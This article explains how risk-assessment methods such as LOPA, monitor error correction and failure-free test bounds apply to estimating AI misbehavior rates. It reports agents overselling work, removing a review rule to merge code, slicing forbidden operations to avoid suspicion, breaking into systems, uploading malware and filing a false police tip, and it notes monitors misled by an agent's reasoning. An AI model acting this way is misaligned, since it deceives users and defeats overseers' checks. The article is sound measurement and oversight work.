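# Can quantitative risk assessment give credible frequencies for AI misbehavior?

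## How risk models turn failures into frequencies

Quantitative risk assessment is a set of methods for estimating how often a system will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. Engineers use it in chemical plants, nuclear power and aviation, where the worst accidents happen too rarely for anyone to estimate their rate by counting. So they count smaller failures (a pump that does not start, an operator who misses an alarm) and calculate how often those will combine to cause an accident. Then they compare that frequency with the level a company or regulator has decided to tolerate.

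Whether the same calculation works for artificial intelligence is an open question. AI systems sometimes misbehave, meaning they act or answer in ways that break their instructions, permissions or safety rules. The cause may be an error, the system's own pursuit of a goal, or a user who induced the misbehavior. Most of these incidents do little damage. The hard part is estimating, before serious harm has happened, how often an incident will cause it.

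### Risk, frequency and exposure

The usual definition of risk comes from nuclear engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The risk is the whole list of answers, with one entry per scenario. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the popular shortcut "probability times consequence" because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death.

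The likelihood column usually holds a frequency, which Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research center, defines as the number of occurrences of some event in a defined interval of time. In the simplest case a frequency is a product:

frequency = N × p

Here N is the number of uses in a year (the exposure), and p is the probability that a single use contains the failure in question (the failure rate per use).

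After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined the risk calculations of companies that store petrol and similar liquids. One company filled a tank 192 times a year and put the chance that a supervisor would send the fuel to the wrong tank at 0.0037 per fill, which gives 192 × 0.0037 = 0.71 wrong-tank transfers a year. It put the chance of miscalculating the free space in the tank at 0.048 per fill, or about nine errors a year.

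In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a coding agent, which is an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, runs 10 million sessions a year. One session in 10,000 contains an unauthorized destructive action, such as deleting a database that the agent had no permission to touch. N × p gives 1,000 such sessions a year.

That figure can't be interpreted without defining the event, the unit of use and the period. The definition of the event must specify whether a failed attempt at deletion counts, and whether deleting a temporary file does. If a session holds 50 commands and a bad session usually holds one bad command, then 1 in 10,000 per session describes the same behavior as 1 in 500,000 per command, but a developer who quotes the second figure will look fifty times safer. If customers double their use, the yearly frequency doubles even though p doesn't change.

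One company in the British review made this mistake too when it set its limit for tolerable risk at 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). Chambers and colleagues objected that nobody had written down "risk of what, to what and from what". It was also unclear whether the limit covered every hazard a worker faced on the site or only those of a single tank. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, says that industry normally states risks per year, which keeps the estimates consistent. MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Some activities suit a different unit, such as the mission in spaceflight, but comparing a per-mission figure with a yearly one requires the number of missions per year.

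### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The coding agent's 1 in 10,000 could have come from a log of 10 million sessions, 1,000 of them bad. It could also be an expert's judgment about an agent that nobody has released yet. Kaplan and Garrick thought that much of the long quarrel over the meaning of probability came from using one word for both things, so they used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which anyone can in principle measure, and "probability" for a degree of belief. To define degrees of belief, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

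In risk assessment, a degree of belief is usually about a frequency. An analyst doesn't know the agent's true failure rate, so an honest estimate gives a range of possible rates and assigns a probability to each. Kaplan and Garrick call this "probability of frequency". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission follows the same practice. According to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an assessment gives the frequency of each outcome as a distribution because a single number can't express the result.

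The spread mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell (2025) explains with a die in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. If the die is fair, we can't know the next throw, but we know that each face has a 1 in 6 chance. This is random variation, or "aleatory" uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, we don't know the chances themselves. This is lack of knowledge, or "epistemic" uncertainty. According to Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), probability as relative frequency describes random variation well, while probability as degree of belief is suitable for lack of knowledge.

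For the coding agent, lack of knowledge matters far more than chance. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and sessions fail independently, chance alone will nearly always keep the yearly count of destructive sessions between 900 and 1,100. But an analyst might instead be 90% sure that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and give the remaining 10% to a rate of 1 in 1,000. Those beliefs average to about 1 in 9,200, which is close to 1 in 10,000. Yet under either rate the analyst considers possible, the year will almost certainly not bring close to 1,000 destructive sessions. It will bring either about 100 or about 10,000.

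### From first failure to accident

Most failures don't become accidents, because something stops them. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a family of methods for mapping the ways a failure can get past every safeguard. It starts from an initiating event, which is the first failure in a sequence, before any safeguard has acted. In a reactor this might be a broken cooling pipe. An event tree works forward from the initiating event, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails, and ends in outcomes that range from safe recovery to core damage. A fault tree works backward from one failure to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. If the smaller failures must all happen, and are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one is enough, the total is a little less than their sum. For example, one safeguard in the British review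 was a level gauge with an operator watching it. The gauge and the operator each fail with probability 0.1, and either failure defeats the safeguard, so the safeguard fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. To get the frequency of an outcome, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path of the event tree, then adds up the paths that end in that outcome.

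Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a shortcut through the event tree. It follows a single path, the one on which every safeguard fails. Each safeguard is a protection layer, and each has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, writes the method as one equation, which in words is:

event frequency = initiating frequency × product of the layers' failure probabilities

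The first factor is in events per year and the others are pure numbers, so the result is also in events per year. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped originate the method, estimate in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that engineers have probably performed several million of these analyses. They claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy for the method, and only when the analyst follows the rules.

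The rules mostly concern which safeguards an analyst may count. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft of the international standard for the process industry, dated November 2000. Under that draft a layer had to:

- cut the risk at least tenfold, and be available at least 90% of the time;
- exist specifically to prevent or soften one hazardous event;
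- work independently of the other layers;
- be dependable, with a design that deals with both random and systematic failures;
- allow regular testing, so that someone can check that it still works.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Jahanian points out that the initiating event must not disable a layer either. If layers share a cause of failure, Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to use fault trees and event trees instead of LOPA.

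A site that uses a failure probability from a handbook has to show that it holds locally, maintain the equipment so that the figure stays accurate, and keep records that would reveal any decline in reliability. For example, several companies found that relief valves, which open to release excess pressure, failed between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 time in 50. But many relief valves have a second valve in the same pipe, which workers close during maintenance, and the chance that someone had left that one shut was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 25. The industry's guidelines committee therefore set the failure probability of this arrangement at 1 in 10 until a site could show that its own was lower.

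The draft standard's own worked example concerns a reactor that makes plastics. If the cooling water stops, pressure can rise until a column attached to the reactor bursts and releases flammable vapor. The analysts in the example assign these values:

| Factor | Value | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling water stops | 0.1 per year | One loss in 15 years, rounded up |
| Control loop fails to shut off the steam | 0.1 | No disabling failure on record; the rules allow no lower value |
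| Operator fails to act on the alarm | 0.1 | An operator is always in the control room |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | Yearly tests, no blockage in 15 years |
| Something ignites the vapor | 0.1 | Explosion-proof electrics, controls on replacing them |
| Someone is in the area | 0.1 | Restricted access during operation |

The product is 10⁻⁷ per year, or one such fire in 10 million years of operation. No plant will run long enough to check that figure, so its credibility depends entirely on the six factors, which are not equally well supported. The first is based on a count, but that count is only one. The last two, the probabilities of ignition and of people being present, are not safeguards in the ordinary sense. Bridges and colleagues advise leaving such factors out, because estimates below 1 for them have proved wrong in real catastrophes. Setting both to 1 raises the result for the same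 plant a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁵ per year.

### The same sum for a coding agent

Give the invented coding agent three protection layers. A permission check should refuse the destructive command, and fails with probability 0.1. An automated monitor should halt the session, and fails with probability 0.01. A backup should restore the data, and also fails with probability 0.01. Then:

1,000 initiating events a year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 serious losses a year

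That is one serious loss per century on average, or about a 1% chance in any given year. With 10 million sessions a year, the chance is 1 in a billion per session.

A developer could check a layer's failure probability from ordinary use only if enough destructive actions reach that layer. Of the 1,000 destructive actions, 100 get past the permission check, so a year of records gives a good estimate for that layer, provided that somebody notices the failures. Only one gets past the monitor, so the backup faces one real demand a year. At a failure probability of 0.01, it would fail once a century on average. Ordinary use therefore provides almost no evidence about the backup, and the developer has to test it deliberately many times, much as the plant tests its relief valve every year.

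Errors in the same direction also compound when the values are multiplied. If the failure rate per session and the three layer values are each three times too low, the true frequency is 81 times the estimate, and one loss per century becomes about four every five years. Chambers and colleagues noted that most of the plant studies they reviewed seemed not to test for this.

Writers on AI have begun to use the same arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the product rule for attacks on generative AI, provided the layers fail independently. It also includes the complaint that everyone recommends layers while "nobody says what a layer is worth". *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to the three layers of its example agent. These values are illustrative,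 and the paper says explicitly that they don't certify any real deployment.

### Why a plant can believe its numbers

When an industrial plant's frequency estimates are credible, it is because the equipment changes little, engineers know how it fails, there are records of past failures, and nobody is trying to cause them. AI falls short on all four conditions, but more on some than others.

Old failure records are useful for predicting a new valve's failures only if the new valve behaves like the old one. This assumption, that the failure rate stays the same between the period measured and the period predicted, is called stationarity. It is never exactly true. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* notes that US nuclear plants have generally performed better since the 1980s and early 1990s, which is why the laboratory keeps revising its averages. These revisions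 can be slow. The original set typically used data from 1998 to 2002, and the third update, *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, uses data through 2020. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a model within months and change its instructions and tools in between.

Those nuclear records also distinguish between pumps that fail to start, pumps that start and then stop, and pumps that were out of service for maintenance. Safety engineers usually have years or decades of such data, along with detailed causal models of the process, whereas "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks", according to the MIRI essay. This contrast is a little too harsh, because an AI system gets more use than any valve, and 10 million sessions a year provide a great deal of data about a failure that people can see.

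But many AI failures are hard to see. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, like a flat tire on a moving car, from hidden ones, like a flat spare in the trunk. A deleted database is soon noticed, but a false report that a task succeeded may never be discovered, and so never be counted. Training may also turn evident failures into hidden ones, a problem with no counterpart in a refinery. The MIRI essay warns that a developer who trains a model to pass tests for deception may also be training it to deceive better.

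The last condition is that no adversary is searching for the system's weaknesses. Where people with opposed aims are involved, Paté-Cornell uses game analysis, in which the probabilities depend on what each side knows, wants and can do. Some users try to make AI systems misbehave, and this can greatly reduce a layer's value. The three-layer paper cites results on queries that fall outside a system's intended domain. Without a dedicated monitor, leading language models failed to detect 12% of these queries when users asked directly and 71% after adversarial rewording. An analyst therefore has to specify who the users will be before entering that layer in the formula.

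## Counting misbehavior in real use

The coding agent's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was an assumption. Once an agent is in use, its developer can try to measure the rate, because each session leaves a transcript of the user's requests, the commands the agent ran, the results, and often the agent's written reasoning. Nobody can read 10 million transcripts, so another AI model, which researchers call a judge or a monitor, does most of the reading.

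### Turning transcripts into a rate

Counting starts with a rubric, a written definition of the event precise enough for two readers of the same transcript to reach the same verdict. The judge applies the rubric to every transcript, and people check a sample of its verdicts. The analyst then divides the number of cases by the exposure.

An August 2026 study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions used this method. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from the researchers' own use of coding agents. The researchers looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by deleting a test that its code fails.

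Most of each rubric covers cases that readers might judge differently. A false claim counts even if the agent later corrects it. Skipping a check also counts, even if the agent tells the user, unless the user knowingly approved it. A case was severe only if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product, or if the conduct was flagrant. In one severe case, a project required a reviewer's approval before anyone could merge changes into the main version of the code. The agent removed that rule, merged its changes and put the rule back. In a milder case, an agent switched off the automatic checks on a change, apparently out of habit, but a person still had to review the change before it took effect.

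Claude Fable, an AI model, drafted each rubric from a description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote the drafts by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases judged severe, compared the verdicts with a small set they had labeled themselves, and revised the rubrics. Then they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the strongest case it could against each severe verdict and decide whether to uphold it. The final judge, Claude Opus 5, found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

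The second check could only lower these figures, because GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed severe verdicts but not the sessions the judge had passed. Under the rubric, the judge also had to treat missing evidence as a reason not to call a case severe. And the researchers found lies of omission hard to catch, since finding one means checking the whole transcript for something that isn't there. The 2% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as a count of behavior that fits the rubric.

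It is much less certain that the 2% rate applies to anyone else's agents. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. The usual margin-of-error formula, which assumes that sessions are independent, would put the uncertainty at a few tenths of a percentage point. But with almost half the cases coming from one person, a different sample of users could plausibly have given half the rate or double it.

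The 1.9% figure is a share of all the same user's sessions, but many coding sessions have no check for an agent to evade. If only one in four of the user's sessions had a check, the rate would be 7.6% among sessions where evasion was possible, and a company that requires review everywhere should plan for that higher rate.

The researchers broke the results down by model but warned against comparing the models. Each model had worked on a different, non-random part of the data, and people choose different models for different jobs. A model with a high rate may have had harder tasks or stricter rules to follow. A fair comparison would need every model to attempt the same tasks.

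### A much lower rate at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported results from the first five months. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end. It looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or company security rules, assigns a category and severity level, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Less than 0.1% of the traffic goes unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local setups.

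In those five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents at work. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately try to provoke misbehavior. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. In one case Tarre describes, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a forbidden operation into small steps so that none would look suspicious. It eventually switched to a permitted approach.

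If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the rate of moderate alerts was between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90,000. The August study's rate for monitor evasion was about 1 in 53, roughly 400 to 1,700 times higher.

Missed cases alone are an unlikely explanation. If 1.9% of 20 million trajectories had contained something the monitor should flag, it would have missed more than 99.7% of those 380,000 cases. Yet according to Tarre, it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. A monitor that missed nearly everything would not have done so, although this is a weak test because employees report only what they happen to notice.

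The definition of the event probably matters more. The August study counted an agent's behavior as severe if it put unreviewed code into a shared project or knowingly claimed to have run tests that it hadn't. An OpenAI security team might well rank many of those sessions below "moderate". The populations also differ. OpenAI's figure covers one company's staff and systems, while the August study drew partly on public sessions in which users had set their own rules. Removing the red-teaming cases would lower OpenAI's rate further and widen the gap.

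Differences in units can also produce a large gap between reported rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long coding session can contain hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and failures were independent, a session of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one failure. OpenAI counts alerts in conversations but exposure in trajectories.

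Someone would have to apply one rubric to both sets of transcripts to find out how much each cause contributes. Until then, neither rate can stand in for the other. Neither rate can be used for the invented coding agent either, because its initiating event was an unauthorized destructive action, which is only a small part of what the two monitors looked for.

### When most of the flags are wrong

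A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of bad sessions that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of all sessions that it flags is then:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the invented agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The judge catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 clean session in 1,000, which sounds like a good judge. Over 10 million sessions it produces these results:

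| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad sessions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean sessions | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 flags are real, or about 8%. A developer who treated the flagged rate as the failure rate would overestimate it elevenfold. The false flags also make trends hard to see, because if the agent's true failure rate doubled, the flagged rate would rise by only 8%.

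Most flags from the judge in the table are false because misbehavior is so rare. If the true rate were 2%, near the August study's figures, about 95% of the same judge's flags would be real. This is also why a judge's score on a test set doesn't carry over to real use. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI tested judges on a collection in which problem cases were much more common than in real traffic. That is a sensible way to compare judges, and it showed that more capable models judge better. But if 30% of the test cases were bad, about 99.7% of the flags from the judge in the table would be correct, compared with 8% in real use.

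Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.00109 − 0.00100) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which comes back to 1 in 10,000. The two numbers in the numerator are nearly equal, so a small error in either one changes the estimate a lot. If the developer thinks the false-positive rate is 0.0009 when it is really 0.0010, the estimate doubles. If the developer thinks it is 0.0011, the estimate is negative. To get the failure rate to within about 20%, the developer would need to know the false-positive rate to within about 2%, which would take hand checks of some 3 million clean sessions.

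Checking a sample of the flags takes far less work. If people read 500 of the 10,899 flags, chosen at random, they will find about 41 real ones. That implies about 900 real flags in total, with a typical error of around 15%, and the calculation doesn't require the false-positive rate. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives about 1,000 bad sessions. This only works if the readers judge the flags reliably, which is easier for a deleted database than for a misleading summary.

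The sensitivity is harder to check, because the missed cases are among the sessions that the judge passed. The table has 100 of them among nearly 10 million passed sessions, so a person who read 1,000 of those sessions would almost certainly find none. But if the judge had missed 10,000 bad sessions instead of 100, the true failure rate would be eleven times higher, and a sample of 1,000 would still contain no bad sessions 37% of the time.

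Developers can plant failures and see how many the judge catches, but planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. OpenAI's latest monitor caught every case in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI cautioned that the test was easier than real use in several ways. According to Tarre, OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended traffic. The monitor's 1,000 alerts therefore do not give an upper limit on the number of moderate cases. Statisticians can calculate an upper bound from the absence of top-severity alerts, but it applies only to cases the monitor would have caught.

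### Events found late or never

Even a developer with full access to its own records can miss serious events for months. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions for each exercise said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, which dated from January, was discovered in August in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out, from runs that also had internet access.

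Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that few such cases remained in those records, although either pass could have missed some. If each pass caught 90% of the relevant cases that reached it, the search would catch 81% overall.

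The two scans also show how much a rate depends on the choice of exposure. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second figure is not very useful as a failure rate, because most of those transcripts did not involve a cybersecurity exercise accidentally connected to the internet. The right exposure is the number of exercises connected this way. The first scan came closer, but it covered transcripts in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, and it left some out.

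Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor judged that nobody was being harmed. The correction formula assumes that sensitivity is the same for all bad sessions, but if a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor, sensitivity may be lowest for the cases that matter most to a risk estimate.

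Less severe events can take even more luck to find. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee requirement for data, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but limited that judgment to the cases it had "identified to date".

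One of the forms was a Philadelphia police tip form about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled it in on July 18, during a test in which it carried out example tasks on random web pages, and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police system marked the message as spam and nobody read it. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, because it had begun to review old test transcripts in July and left the tests it considered lower-risk until last. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7.

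A count of July's events would have missed this one if it had been made in August. If every such event took 72 days to surface, a report on the latest two months would always show none. Insurers face a similar problem with claims that arrive late, and they correct for it using the delays of past claims. This method works only for events that somebody eventually finds, so it can't account for a false tip that went to a spam folder and was never read.

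The case also shows how hard it is to write a rubric. Claude's instructions told it not to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but they didn't forbid submitting forms. A rubric that counted only broken instructions might have missed a false witness statement to the police. It is also unclear what counts as one event. Novaknown also reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. These could be counted as 20 failures, two failures, or one fault in the design of a test.

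Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). That is a reasonable precaution for a company that doesn't know its monitor's sensitivity.

### Why incident databases can't supply a rate

Outsiders don't have the transcripts, so they collect incidents that become public. The number that reaches a database is a product of four factors:

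recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate per use × share detected × share reported

An incident database records how many incidents were reported, but not how much the agents were used or what share of failures went unrecorded. If recorded incidents double in a year while use triples, and detection and reporting stay the same, the failure rate has fallen by a third. If developers improve their monitors, recorded incidents can rise even as the agents get safer.

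*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR picked them as the most interesting after finding more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. Another 24 come from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts reflects which company publishes detailed accounts, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often.

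Selection also affects the catalogue's most reassuring finding, which is that the agent took no effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of the 44 cases. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to catch or report far more severe incidents.

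Some databases also count events that happened only in a laboratory. The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has an entry titled *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026). It describes research in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations. Nobody was harmed, so the monitor classes it as a "hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards are useful warnings, but a count of failures that includes them depends partly on how much safety research companies publish.

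Laws that require companies to report incidents would raise the share reported more than the share detected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that every such duty begins only when a company knows of an incident, and that finding out can be expensive. A strict reporting rule without a duty to search could even reward a company for not looking. To make a reported count usable as a frequency, the company would also have to publish how many sessions it searched, the rubric it used, and how often its judge missed planted failures.

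## What failure-free tests can show

Suppose the developer of the invented coding agent tests its rarely needed backup by deleting 300 test databases, and the backup restores every one. The backup could still fail, but a high failure probability is hard to believe, because a backup that failed one time in ten would almost certainly have failed at least once in 300 tries.

### The rule of three

If the backup fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. To get an upper limit on p, statisticians find the value at which it has shrunk to 5%:

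(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the solution is close to p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 tests and no failures, the limit is about 0.01.

The limit is a 95% upper confidence bound, meaning that if the true failure probability were 0.01 or more, at least 95% of such test series would contain a failure. The probability that the true value is below 0.01 need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

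Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives exact sample sizes for several rates. The same formula gives these for the coding agent:

| Claim | Clean tests needed |
| --- | --- |
| Permission check fails at most 1 time in 10 | 29 |
| Monitor fails at most 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| Backup fails at most 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| At most 1 session in 10,000 contains a destructive action | 29,956 |
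| At most 1 session in a billion ends in a serious loss | about 3 billion |

To pass a failure-free test series reliably, a safeguard must have a much lower failure rate than the one claimed for it. A backup that fails 1 time in 100 has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often still has about a 25% chance of failing at least once.

For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. British nuclear regulators recommend this level (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020, *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*). Engineers at the Sizewell B power station put the reactor's shutdown software through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails at most 1 time in 1,000, for which the rule requires about 4,600 failure-free tests.

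Bishop and Povyakalo also list the conditions that an international safety standard sets for such tests. The mix of test cases must match the mix of real demands, the tests must be independent, and the testers must notice every failure. A reactor protection system nearly meets these conditions. Every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so a failure is obvious, and the software returns to the same starting state each time.

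A coding agent is a harder case because its developer may not know the mix of real requests, and the agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. The developer also depends on an imperfect judge to find the failures. If the judge catches only 90% of bad sessions, 30,000 sessions with no confirmed failures support a limit of 1 in 9,000, rather than 1 in 10,000 with a perfect judge. If the judge also wrongly flags 1 clean session in 1,000, people will have to read about 30 false alarms before they can conclude that there were no confirmed failures.

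### Tests that find a failure

When some tests fail, analysts can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. The upper end of a 95% interval is the failure probability at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the probability at which the observed number or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

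Kaur applies it to Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an early model. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, but the interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the data are consistent with rates that differ almost tenfold.

Failures also increase the number of tests needed to support a limit. To support a limit of 0.01, the backup's developer needs 299 tests if none may fail, 473 if one may fail and 628 if two may. The developer has to choose among these plans in advance. Suppose the developer planned 299 tests, saw one failure and then extended the series to 473. A backup that fails 1 time in 100 could then pass with no failures in 299 tests or with one failure in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

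Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by correcting the software after a failure and starting the tests again from zero. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failure would also have to start again, unless there is a sound way to carry evidence over from the old version.

### Why 30,000 sessions may count as 300

The rule of three counts independent tests, but people who write test sets usually start from a limited number of templates and produce many variants of each. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

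effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if variants of one template behave no more alike than unrelated prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants per template, a correlation of only 0.1 cuts the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal size.

If the coding agent's developer builds 30,000 test sessions from 300 templates, with 100 variants each, a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template makes them equivalent to about 2,750 independent sessions. If no session fails, the result supports an upper limit of roughly 1 in 900 on the failure rate. If the correlation is 1, the sessions are equivalent to only 300 independent ones, and the limit is 1 in 100.

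Kaur treats the formula as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation statistically to get a formal bound. But if no session failed, the data can't show whether failures cluster, so the developer has to take the correlation from other tests or assume a cautious value.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic drew five answers to each of the 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, but it reported failures by prompt, counting four. On one of those four prompts, the model failed in about half of its answers. The failure rate per answer, which is the rate users would experience, can't be calculated from the published figures.

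Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. They found that when an assessor isn't sure that runs are independent, a growing record of failure-free runs can eventually make the assessor less confident in the software. A long failure-free record could come from software that rarely fails, or from software that fails in long bursts and hasn't had one yet. In some cases a few isolated failures would be more reassuring than none, because they would be evidence against bursts. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor has a certain amount of confidence before it starts.

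### How far a clean result should change a belief

A confidence bound does not account for what the developer knew beforehand. Kaur also examines how far a clean result should move someone who is deciding between two possible failure rates. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000. The second rate is 50% lower, the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. On AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 test prompts, the chance of a clean result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 (59% divided by 77%). After a clean result, a person who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%.

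Smaller test sets are more likely to miss rare failures. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, and a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all of them 73.1% of the time.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, a clean result moves even odds to about 14 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. Even one harmful answer would favor the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. Kaur finds that, with 520 prompts, a clean result moves belief further than a single failure would only when the higher rate is above about 1 in 750. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

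How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. To accept that a model fails at half a given rate rather than at the full rate, this regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure if the given rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Within that limit, even a test with no failures could not double the odds of the lower rate when the given rate is below about 1 in 72,000. The limit is debatable, since Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, but writing millions of independent prompts would be much harder than running millions of variants.

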